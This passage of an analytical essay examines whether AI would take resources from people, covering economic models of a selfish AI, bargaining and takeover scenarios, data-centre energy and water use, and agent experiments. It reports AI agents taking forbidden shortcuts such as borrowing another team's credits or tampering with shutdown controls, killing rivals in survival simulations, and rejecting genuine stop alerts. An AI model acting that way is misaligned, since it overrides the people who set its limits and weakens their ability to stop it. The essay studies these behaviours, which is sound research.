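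The economist Anton Korinek makes a similar point about history in a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*. For most of the past, land was scarce and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made labour scarce, and AI could reverse this. Owners of land and other natural resources now receive only a small share of income, so scarce land has only a weak effect on wages. This effect would become important only after a great deal of growth.

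People might also keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described an experiment to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which buyers valued a one-off art print much more highly if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned that there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI-made one.

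However, Patel observed that people who sold each other services would spend part of their income on goods from the machine economy, while machines would have no reason to buy coffee from a human barista. Performers, waiters and therapists could earn money that other people already had, but not much from AI systems. Whether people could afford food would then depend mainly on what they owned.

### When a selfish AI would tax rather than steal

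In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc that people own, and it can either buy or steal it. It buys the zinc if a government can punish theft severely enough and if doing so costs less than allowing the theft. Thompson then removes people's protections from the model one at a time.

Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but people can flee to a rival AI that takes less. The AI may then take only part of their zinc each year so that they stay. This version assumes that the AIs can't rob one another and that people can take their ability to produce zinc with them.

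If a single AI rules everyone, people have nowhere to go. It may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose all their zinc have little reason to produce more. In both versions, the AI holds back if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is what it gets every year if it takes a moderate amount. The discount factor δ is close to 1 if the AI is patient.

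If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax people as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Any AI that plans decades ahead would have a δ well above that. Thompson therefore warns against training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have suggested as a way to stop them from seeking power. A powerful AI trained this way would have more reason to take everything at once.

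The result seems at first to hold even if human output becomes negligible. If people produced only a millionth as much as the AI's own economy, S, s and T could all be tiny, but the condition depends only on their relative sizes. A patient AI would still prefer a small tax every year to a small theft followed by almost nothing.

But the AI might do better than either by clearing people off the land and using machines there instead. If the machines produced 60 a year, s would be 60, more than the 40 it could get in tax, and no amount of patience would make it hold back. If clearing the land were costly at first but paid off over many years, a patient AI would be more willing to do it than an impatient one.

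Thompson rules this out by assuming that the AI gets less in later years if it takes everything now. He uses comparative advantage to argue that human labour would still have value, because the AI could put its computing power to better use than making zinc, for example by designing spacecraft or microscopic machines. This is a good reason to leave zinc to people while computing power is scarce, but a much weaker one once simple robots can do the mining, because people need food and living space however little they produce. The tax would have to be worth more than everything the AI could do with the resources that keep people alive.

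Competition between AIs would protect people less for the same reason. A ruler competes for taxpayers but has no selfish reason to welcome people who use more than they produce.

In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves unless the AI pays in advance for more. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it pays if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Otherwise it ignores people, because stealing the little they have isn't worth the effort. This result depends on the AI wanting something that only people can supply and having no use for the land they live on.

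Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but pollutes their environment. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since the AI would want nothing they had, and if it did want something, it could take it.

He doesn't claim that any of these bargains would be good for people. An AI that lived on human output might keep people as slaves and give them healthcare and education because healthy, skilled slaves produce more.

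### Bargaining and war

War between people and AI would destroy things that both sides want, so some agreement would usually leave both better off than fighting. Suppose an AI has a 98% chance of winning everything but would lose the equivalent of 1% of the total by fighting. It expects to end up with 97% if it fights, so it should accept any deal that gives people up to 3%.

The losses from fighting give people a reason to hope for an agreement, but they also limit what people can demand. If the AI were certain to win and would lose only 0.01% of the resources by fighting, it would have no selfish reason to give people more than 0.01%. By comparison, eight billion people living at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 per square kilometre, would need around 6 million square kilometres, or nearly 5% of the world's ice-free land. Bangladesh grows most of its own rice but imports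 much of its wheat and cooking oil.

If the AI could reach the rest of the solar system, 0.01% of all the resources there would be far more than people need. Bargaining is therefore least promising if an AI becomes strong enough to win a conflict with few losses while it is still confined to the Earth. Before the AI is that strong, people could get better terms by threatening to destroy power stations and data centres. That threat would be much less effective once the AI had spread its equipment over many places.

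Rational opponents sometimes fight even when a deal would be better for both. The political scientist James Fearon offered three explanations in 1995. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, neither may be able to trust the other to keep its promises, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a holy city. Land and energy are easy to divide, so the third explanation wouldn't apply to a conflict over them. An AI could reduce the risk of misjudgment by proving its strength, although a convincing demonstration might do a lot of damage or give away its plans.

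Broken promises are probably the greatest danger. Suppose people get 20% of all resources in a deal with an AI that has an 80% chance of winning a war against them. Five years later, its chance has risen to 99%, and it would gain by breaking the agreement unless fighting were very destructive. If people foresee this, they may attack while they still have a chance, and the AI may strike first because it expects them to. People could ask for a way to punish cheating, such as a switch that would destroy the AI's computers, but the AI would then have a strong reason to disable it.

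### An AI with its own control problem

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a different reason why a selfish AI might hold back. He imagines an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants paperclips starts as the weakest. If it could make itself stronger, and each gain in strength brought in more resources than it used up, the AI would eventually own everything.

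But Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals. To gain the strength to seize resources, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI whose goal was to gain power. This new AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources along with everyone else's. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the new AI switched off. It would face the same problem as people thinking of building a superintelligence.

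The paperclip AI could still build research AIs, because they wouldn't be strong enough to rob it. The research AIs would have the same reason not to build an AI that sought power.

Gans acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal. It also fails if the AI is good enough at designing other AIs to make one that reliably hands over what it seizes. A superintelligence might well manage either. His argument is more convincing for an earlier AI that can see the danger but doesn't yet know how to build a successor it can trust. Such an AI might wait until it had solved that problem.

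Gans concludes that an AI that held back in this way would get all its resources through voluntary trade, and so couldn't make people worse off. But voluntary trade can harm people who aren't party to it. If a landowner sells a field to a data-centre company, both may gain, but the tenant who grew food there loses the field without agreeing to the sale.

### Wheat against solar power

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could happen to everyone. In its scenario, robots with legal rights take over nearly all work and become the main customers as well as the main producers. In more and more regions, landowners earn more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from farming. Food becomes scarce, people no longer have the money or political power to stop the change, and most of them starve. Nobody sets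 out to kill them, although machines kill some people who protest violently.

Solar power already earns far more per hectare than wheat. The table uses round, illustrative figures for a good field in a temperate country. The costs include machinery, upkeep and interest, but not rent.

| Each year, per hectare | Wheat | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 tonnes | 700 megawatt-hours |
| Price | $200 a tonne | $50 a megawatt-hour |
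| Revenue | $1,600 | $35,000 |
| Costs other than land | $1,300 | $31,500 |
| Left to pay for the land | $300 | $3,500 |

Solar power brings in about 22 times as much revenue as wheat from the same land, but most of it pays for the panels, so a solar company can offer about 12 times as much rent as a wheat farmer. Some landowners do choose panels.

Solar farms haven't replaced most cropland, mainly because nobody needs that much electricity. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, and solar farms could produce all of it on less than 3% of today's cropland. Building more panels also lowers the price of power at midday, when they all produce at once. In this example, a 10% fall in the electricity price would leave a solar company unable to offer anything for the land.

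Other obstacles slow the conversion of farmland to solar even where it would be profitable. Solar farms often wait years for a grid connection, and many governments restrict building on good farmland. Companies can also put panels on roofs or in deserts instead. The Sahara alone is more than half the size of all the world's cropland and gets much stronger sunlight than most cropland does.

Food prices would rise as farmland disappeared, so farmers could offer more for the remaining land. A wheat farmer could match the solar company's $3,500 if wheat cost $600 a tonne. A person living entirely on wheat would need about 240 kilograms a year, which would then cost $144 instead of $48. Most people could pay that, though it would be a disaster for the very poorest.

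To take the land anyway, machines would have to outbid the people it feeds. One hectare of this wheat could feed about 33 people. If each could spend $200 a year on wheat, a solar company could outbid them once electricity sold for more than about $53 a megawatt-hour. If each could spend $1,000, the electricity price would have to exceed $90. As electricity prices rose, the poorest would therefore lose their food long before the rich did.

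Electricity couldn't stay that expensive for long while companies could still build solar farms in deserts that generate it for $45 a megawatt-hour. Machines could price most people out of food only if demand for electricity outgrew what deserts and other good sites could supply, or if something kept companies from using those sites. Machines would also need to earn enough from each unit of electricity to pay the higher price.

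Industrial expansion could cause this. Solar farms covering all the world's cropland would produce about 37 times as much electricity as people now use. If demand doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over five years.

### Ownership, taxes and votes

People wouldn't need wages to buy food if they had another source of income. In the output formula with land, landowners receive a fixed share of all income, a tenth in the example. Croplands cover about 12% of the world's ice-free land. If every hectare rented for the same amount, people could rent all of today's cropland for about 1.2% of the world's income, however large the machine economy became.

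A modest tax on machines or land could therefore feed everyone, even if nobody could earn a living by working. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from such taxes, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. People who already owned farmland or shares in AI companies might become very rich.

But these protections would have to last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Governments listen to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so because they need employees and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer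 needed workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, and governments that depended on taxes from those companies would have a reason to pass those laws.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, because their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. In Equatorial Guinea, the same president has ruled since 1979, and most people stayed poor while oil made the elite rich. Norway put much of its oil revenue into a public fund. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, which suggests that people should secure their share before the money arrives. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to work, so its example can't show whether democracy would survive if the government didn't need them.

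Voters might also react too late. Imas told Patel that a sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would be a national emergency, and that governments can spend quickly in an emergency, as they did during the Covid pandemic. He is more worried about a slow decline. American telephone companies replaced their operators with machines over about twenty years, and many operators ended up in worse-paid work, but there was no political crisis.

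In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, some countries give AI systems legal rights and let them run for office before the farmland disappears. Legislators could refuse to pass such laws, and Gans mentions proposals to stop AIs from owning property. These measures would keep people formally in charge, but the owners of AI companies could still buy farmland for their machines, and the poor would then lose their food to rich people rather than to AIs.

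A government can also reserve land for farming. Switzerland requires its cantons to preserve about 440,000 hectares of their best cropland so that the country can grow food in an emergency. A solar company can't get around such a rule by offering more money for the land, but it can lobby the government to change the rule.

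## Observation: what AI takes from people today, and what it still needs from them

AI already uses some of the same resources as people, mainly electricity. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, use a small but quickly growing share of the world's electricity. They are concentrated in a few places, where they can raise other customers' bills. AI still depends on human workers at almost every stage, from mining copper to replacing broken chips.

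### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity the world used (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026), and about 0.3% of all the energy people use.

Much of the electricity data centres use goes to older services such as e-mail and video streaming. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030. In its latest forecast, from November 2026, it expects all data centres together to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by then, and AI-optimised sites to account for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These forecasts imply that AI uses somewhat over a third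 of data centres' electricity today.

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. At that rate, in about 13 years they would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now. The IEA expects much slower growth, largely because manufacturers can't make enough equipment. Its slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), list shortages of gas turbines, transformers, memory chips and grid connections. Spending on data centres has risen sharply, but these shortages have kept the forecast for 2030 close to what it was a year earlier.

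Better efficiency hasn't stopped the growth in AI's energy use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people use AI much more, and for harder tasks, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. So far, demand for AI has kept rising as efficiency improves, as demand for steam power did in the nineteenth century, rather than levelling off as demand for heating does once rooms are warm.

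Data centres' share of electricity use also varies widely by place. They use over 20% of Virginia's electricity, and could use 39–57% by 2030. In Ireland they used 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Data centres accounted for about half the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, as Razzouk (2026) reports in *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says*. Developers won't build all the data centres they have proposed, but in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland the proposed capacity exceeds the local grid's peak load, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian report on the IEA's findings.

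### Water and land

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and the power stations that supply them often use water too. *Energy and AI*, the IEA's 2025 report, puts the total at roughly 560 billion litres a year. That is about one part in 7,000 of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers, though people return much of what they withdraw, which isn't possible with water that evaporates.

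Data centres take even less land. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana may eventually draw 5 gigawatts, and its original site covered about 9 square kilometres, much of it former farmland. At that density, all the world's data centres, with a capacity of about 120 gigawatts, would fit into some 220 square kilometres. Generating their electricity with solar farms as productive as the one in the earlier comparison with wheat would take about 7,000 square kilometres, an area equal to 0.04% of the world's cropland.

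Water use that is small in total can still matter a great deal to one town. In The Dalles, Oregon, a town of about 16,000 people, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the town's supply. Google wanted to build more, and some residents and farmers feared for their wells. In November 2021 the city council approved a deal in which Google agreed to pay about $28.5 million for improvements to the water system and to hand over groundwater rights from an old aluminium smelter.

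When the council voted, residents didn't know how much water Google was using. The city had sued a newspaper to keep the figures secret, and released them only a year later. The deal settled the question of supply by increasing it, which was possible because the town had more groundwater to tap and Google could easily afford the pipes.

### How a new customer can raise or lower bills

A data centre doesn't necessarily make electricity more expensive for everyone else. Much of an electricity bill pays for power stations and lines, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year, sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours and spends 4 cents on fuel for each. Customers pay 14 cents a kilowatt-hour to cover these costs. If a data centre then buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours at the same price as everyone else, and neither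 the fixed costs nor the fuel cost per kilowatt-hour changes, the price falls to about 12.3 cents.

- If the grid has capacity to spare, the price falls to about 12.3 cents, because more customers share the fixed costs.
- If the grid needs new plants and lines that cost $40 million a year, and everyone shares the cost, the price rises to about 15.7 cents.
- If the data centre pays the extra $40 million itself, everyone else pays 12.3 cents.

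It is hard to tell which of these has happened, because companies may put data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. To get around this problem, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, use the 1947 plan for the American interstate highways. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to run along those highways, and the planners could not have known today's electricity prices. After adjusting for population and economic output, the length of highway planned in each state therefore helps to identify data-centre growth that was not a response to electricity prices.

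Watten and colleagues estimate that between 2015 and 2024, doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.1%. (Their equation uses logarithms, so the figure for a doubling should be about 2.4%.) The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate was half as large for 2019 to 2024 and a simpler comparison of changes within each state showed almost no effect. Two of the three researchers also work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund. Still, none of their main estimates shows that data centres raised prices.

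Other researchers have found small increases. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates* describes a University of Southern California study in which doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in household prices, less than a dollar a month. The rise occurred mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which may be less able to protect themselves against higher wholesale prices. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase after a county got its first data centre.

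These results come mostly from years when grids had enough spare capacity. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026) report in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* that American household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. They attribute this to several causes, including storm repairs, wildfire prevention, gas prices and growing demand.

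### Where the grid is short of power

The effect of data centres is much clearer in the region run by PJM, a grid operator that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year. All the winners get the same price, so a small shortage can raise the payment to all of them. For the auction held in December 2025, PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 megawatts, and data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of that increase.

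The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The latest price would have been higher without a cap that PJM agreed with state governors.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculates what power would have cost without data centres in the auctions. In *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), it concludes that data centres added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, an increase of nearly 11%. If utilities passed all of this on, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more each month. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor also attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from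 the last four auctions to data centres. Customers won't pay that whole sum, because some utilities own power stations or have long-term contracts. PJM (2026) makes the same point about its latest auction.

Texas could also run short of electricity. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the state's grid in 2030 with 371 announced data-centre projects, which would add 38.9 gigawatts to existing summer demand of 35 to 85 gigawatts. Without new power plants or transmission lines, the shortfall would be about a tenth or more of the electricity the grid delivered.

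In the main case, companies build enough power plants and power lines to meet demand, but household electricity costs still rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices, so making data centres pay for their own power lines would not eliminate it. Building gas plants next to the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents.

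Companies may never finish many of these projects. But Zhou and colleagues find that even a quarter of the announced demand would cause more than half of the rise in wholesale prices.

The IEA concluded that there is no consistent link between data-centre growth and electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. This fits the evidence from the older studies and from PJM. A large new customer can help other customers while there is spare capacity, but raise their costs once that capacity runs out.

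### Maryland's bills for other states' data centres

Households can pay for data centres far from where they live. Maryland belongs to PJM, so its customers share the cost of the auctions and of new power lines. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that David Lapp, who represents the state's electricity customers, said "hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland". In May 2026 Lapp's office complained to the federal energy regulator that PJM had assigned Marylanders $2 billion in costs for power lines built for data centres. The office expects this to add about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years.

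The price cap saved customers a lot of money, but it didn't produce more electricity. PJM's July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, and PJM now wants to buy that amount separately on 15-year contracts. Lapp's office estimated that the original plan could cost households in one part of Maryland up to $10.63 a month, and those in another part 39 cents. PJM has since proposed dividing the cost based on where large new users are growing.

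The dispute continued into November, when state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had removed data centres from the demand forecast, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. Maryland can't easily protect its own customers, because rejecting data centres at home wouldn't stop Virginia from approving them.

In all these cases, people are competing with other people, some of whom own AI. In The Dalles, for example, Google wanted the water and had to bargain with a city council that could refuse. These disputes are good evidence about how markets and governments treat a rich, fast-growing customer, but not about what a superintelligence would do. They are most relevant to the danger of people being priced out, because that could happen even if no AI had goals of its own.

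### The people between the mine and the chip

An AI can't yet obtain electricity or computers without human help. The table lists the main steps and some of the work people still do.

| Step | Work that machines do | Work that people do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Drive trucks, drill, control furnaces | Plan mines, set explosives, repair machines |
| Making chip-factory equipment | Cut and polish precise parts | Assemble, align and test the equipment |
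| Making chips | Carry and process silicon wafers | Fix faults, adjust processes, service equipment |
| Making turbines and transformers | Cast, cut and weld metal | Wind large transformer coils, assemble, inspect |
| Transport | Steer ships, move containers at some ports | Crew ships, drive most lorries, load odd-shaped cargo |
| Building data centres and power plants | Lift, dig, do a few repetitive jobs | Install pipes, wiring and machinery |
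| Running them | Monitor equipment, balance loads | Replace failed parts, repair storm damage |

Mining shows how uneven automation is. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks since 2008 and driverless ore trains since 2018, with controllers watching from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. But around 45 million people worldwide still mine on a small scale, many with hand tools, and they produce some of the cobalt used in batteries.

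Construction depends even more on people. Robots can lay bricks, tie steel bars and install solar panels, but most can do only one of these jobs, and building sites change every day. Meta expected to need 5,000 construction workers at the busiest stage of the Hyperion project and about 500 permanent employees afterwards.

Factories are much further ahead. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Japanese company Fanuc has a factory where robots help make other robots and can run for weeks without supervision. But it still buys parts from suppliers that employ people. Humanoid robots have also begun doing simple factory jobs. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, one model spent much of 2025 loading metal parts for welding.

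### Does this dependence protect people?

Richards and colleagues expect AI to preserve people because it depends on them. In their 2023 *Noema* essay, they argued that robotics was advancing much more slowly than AI, because people can copy software almost instantly but have to build each robot. Factory data support this claim so far. Companies installed about 526,000 industrial robots in 2021 and 542,000 in 2024, so installations hardly grew while AI advanced very rapidly.

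AI also depends on many people outside the chip factories. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. The suppliers' employees need food, schools and hospitals, so an AI that needed a continuing supply of these machines would have to preserve much of the ordinary economy.

AI can make businesses less dependent on people without ending that dependence. Each driverless truck at a mine removes the need for a few drivers, who then have less bargaining power, even if the mine still needs mechanics. Businesses have a strong incentive to keep reducing the number of workers they need.

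Companies want to save on wages and fill jobs they can't find workers for. Governments want their industries to keep up with foreign competitors, and ageing countries need to replace people who retire. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The IEA describes a race to apply AI across the economy and says China is particularly focused on it. It also reports that venture capital for AI in industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025.

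AI could also make slow robot sales a poor guide to the future. If better software let one robot do many jobs, manufacturers would have a reason to make far more robots. Suppose that full automation took 100 million general-purpose robots. At 542,000 a year, factories would need about 185 years to make them. If output started at that rate and doubled every year, factories would make only 17 million in the first five years but would pass 100 million during the eighth. Most of the change might then happen in the last three years, giving people less warning than they expected.

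Nobody has ever doubled robot production that many times in a row, and shortages of motors, metals and skilled workers would probably slow the growth. The current shortages of turbines and transformers show that money can't remove such limits quickly, though AI could help companies design and build the missing equipment.

### Would people act on the warning?

Opposition to data centres is some evidence that people would intervene at the checkpoints Richards and colleagues describe. Roughly 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre near them, and many towns have temporarily stopped approving new ones. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that Delaware has paused new grid connections above 25 megawatts and that Oregon requires utilities to charge data centres a separate rate.

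However, these measures mostly affect where companies build and who pays. People notice a data centre because it is large and noisy and may raise their bills. They are much less likely to notice that a copper mine has stopped hiring mechanics, which the mine's owners would probably present as good news. Rio Tinto's driverless trucks brought full automation a little closer, but few people saw them as a reason to reconsider AI.

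Counting robots would be less informative than tracking how long mines, chip factories and power stations can run with nobody on site, whether robots can repair other robots, and how many essential parts still come from factories that need human workers. Governments would also need to decide in advance how to respond if these measures changed quickly, because by then their economies might depend on the same machines. For example, AI systems already help to monitor power grids, and switching those systems off would become harder if utilities no longer had enough people to do the work.

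An AI that understood that it depended on people would also have a reason to help them design better robots, and companies would probably welcome the help.

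## Experiments: do current AI systems seek resources?

Today's AI systems seldom take more resources than they need when they can finish a task by permitted means. They do so more often when those means fail, or when a simulated world has too little for everyone. Most of the evidence comes from tests of *agents*, language models that can run commands and use other tools.

### Three explanations for taking resources

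An AI agent might take computing time that belongs to another team for several reasons. It may have learned a drive to acquire resources whatever its task. It may just be persistent, and take the computing time because its task needs more. Or it may be imitating the human writing it learned from, which includes many stories about castaways fighting over food and robots trying to rule the world. If a test reads like one of those stories, a language model may continue it.

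Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of a test and keeping the rest the same.

| Change to the test | Learned drive | Persistence | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra resources don't help with the task | Still takes them | Leaves them | Depends on the story |
| A permitted route works just as well | Still takes extra | Mostly uses the permitted route | Depends on the story |
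| The wording changes but the choices don't | Little change | Little change | Large change |

Persistence is a less harmless explanation than it may sound, because instrumental convergence requires only persistence, and a persistent AI with a big enough task could use a lot of resources.

### Ordinary office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most informative test so far. It gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget, and the agent can take credits from another team without asking the finance department. In another, the agent can submit a job through an account it isn't supposed to use, which has a larger computing quota. Other shortcuts involve tampering with shutdown or maintenance controls. Each model did every task three times in each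 of eight versions, for 1,680 runs in total.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it. How often the agents took the shortcut depended heavily on the version of the task.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
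| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route can't succeed | 37 |

This pattern fits persistence best. Agents almost never took a shortcut that didn't help them, even when they had permission, and in 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review supported, they had tried the official route first. The pattern is weaker evidence against a learned drive, because the agents had no later task where they could use anything they gained.

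Even when the official route couldn't succeed, agents didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the shortcut rate fell from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18 when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reminded the models of the policy. It fell by the same amount when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

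*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found very few signs of AI models gathering resources, giving themselves extra access, resisting termination or hiding what they did. Seven models looked after a Linux computer in a sealed test environment. Each model did a series of ten tasks, ten times in each of four versions of the test, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another AI model flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks.

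To check the judge, Azarm and colleagues also ran 40 tests in which they told a model to acquire extra privileges and keep going after a signal to stop. The judge flagged all 40, so it can detect blatant power-seeking, but it might miss subtler cases.

Some versions included a warning that the models would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tasks. A strong survival drive should have made the models seek more power in response. The flagged rate was 1% with the warning alone and 2% without it, a difference of only about seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the warning, but it went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly said why.

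Power-seeking was more common on hard tasks, occurring in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, which again suggests persistence. But confusion can produce the same behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, partly because it saw the names of later tasks, guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero, but this may be more because it usually gave up on difficult tasks than because it had good values.

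The low overall rate also depends on what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent a model a security alert telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, although the alerts contained the correct code. The models' stated reason was that the sender might be an impostor. That is a sensible concern for a system administrator, but an AI that mistakes its owners for impostors is still hard to stop. Azarm and colleagues scored these rejections separately, as resistance to a change of goal, so the overall rate doesn't include them.

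### Scarcity in simulated worlds

Simulations have produced much more alarming numbers. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 computer model in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In their version, language models controlled the agents. Each agent used up energy every turn and died when it ran out. It could look for more, share what it had, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

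In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models, apparently six times each, judging by the percentages they reported. GPT-4o killed the other agent in five of its six trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in three. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in five trials.

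Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from three to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at three. They take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier aggression came from a genuine survival instinct, but it seems to fit imitation at least as well, because the extra sentence didn't change how much energy the agents had or what would happen when it ran out. The instructions also told every agent that it could "attack and kill" others for their energy, which may have suggested the attacks. And with only six trials, a difference as large as five against one would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

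Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would risk their lives for a task. They told the agents to fetch treasure, in some trials along a safe path and in others through deadly poison. GPT-4o always fetched it when the path was safe, but went through the poison in only two of six trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the poison every time. The survival instinct can't be very general if several of the stronger models ignore it when told to fetch treasure.

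In a larger world with plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near the food once they had enough, much like the AI with a fixed-amount goal in the earlier comparison of goals. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, which is harder to interpret because exploring is not the same as hoarding.

### Sharing a common supply

Other experiments let several agents draw on a shared renewable resource, so taking too much now leaves everyone with less later. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of shared fisheries and pastures, few models kept the resource from running out. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failed because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

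*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) included a control condition with plenty for everyone. Four copies of a model each had spare electricity by day and a shortage at night, and all could draw on a shared reserve. Each copy was told to keep its own supply running, and none was told to protect the reserve. The 180 runs, each 24 rounds long, used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3.

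The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. All three models sustained the reserve when it could renew itself by at least that much each round, but drained it when it could renew itself by only 10 or 9.2 kilowatt-hours. A calculation showed that the agents could have sustained it even then by using less or contributing more.

In this experiment, abundance did protect a shared resource, as the sceptics would expect. But each agent needed a fixed amount of electricity, and the rules didn't let it request more from the reserve than it needed that night. In the scarcest condition, the agents' requests averaged about 11.1 kilowatt-hours a round over the first 12 rounds, almost exactly what they needed. The experiment shows that the agents failed to hold back in a shortage, but it couldn't test whether they would hoard when electricity was plentiful.

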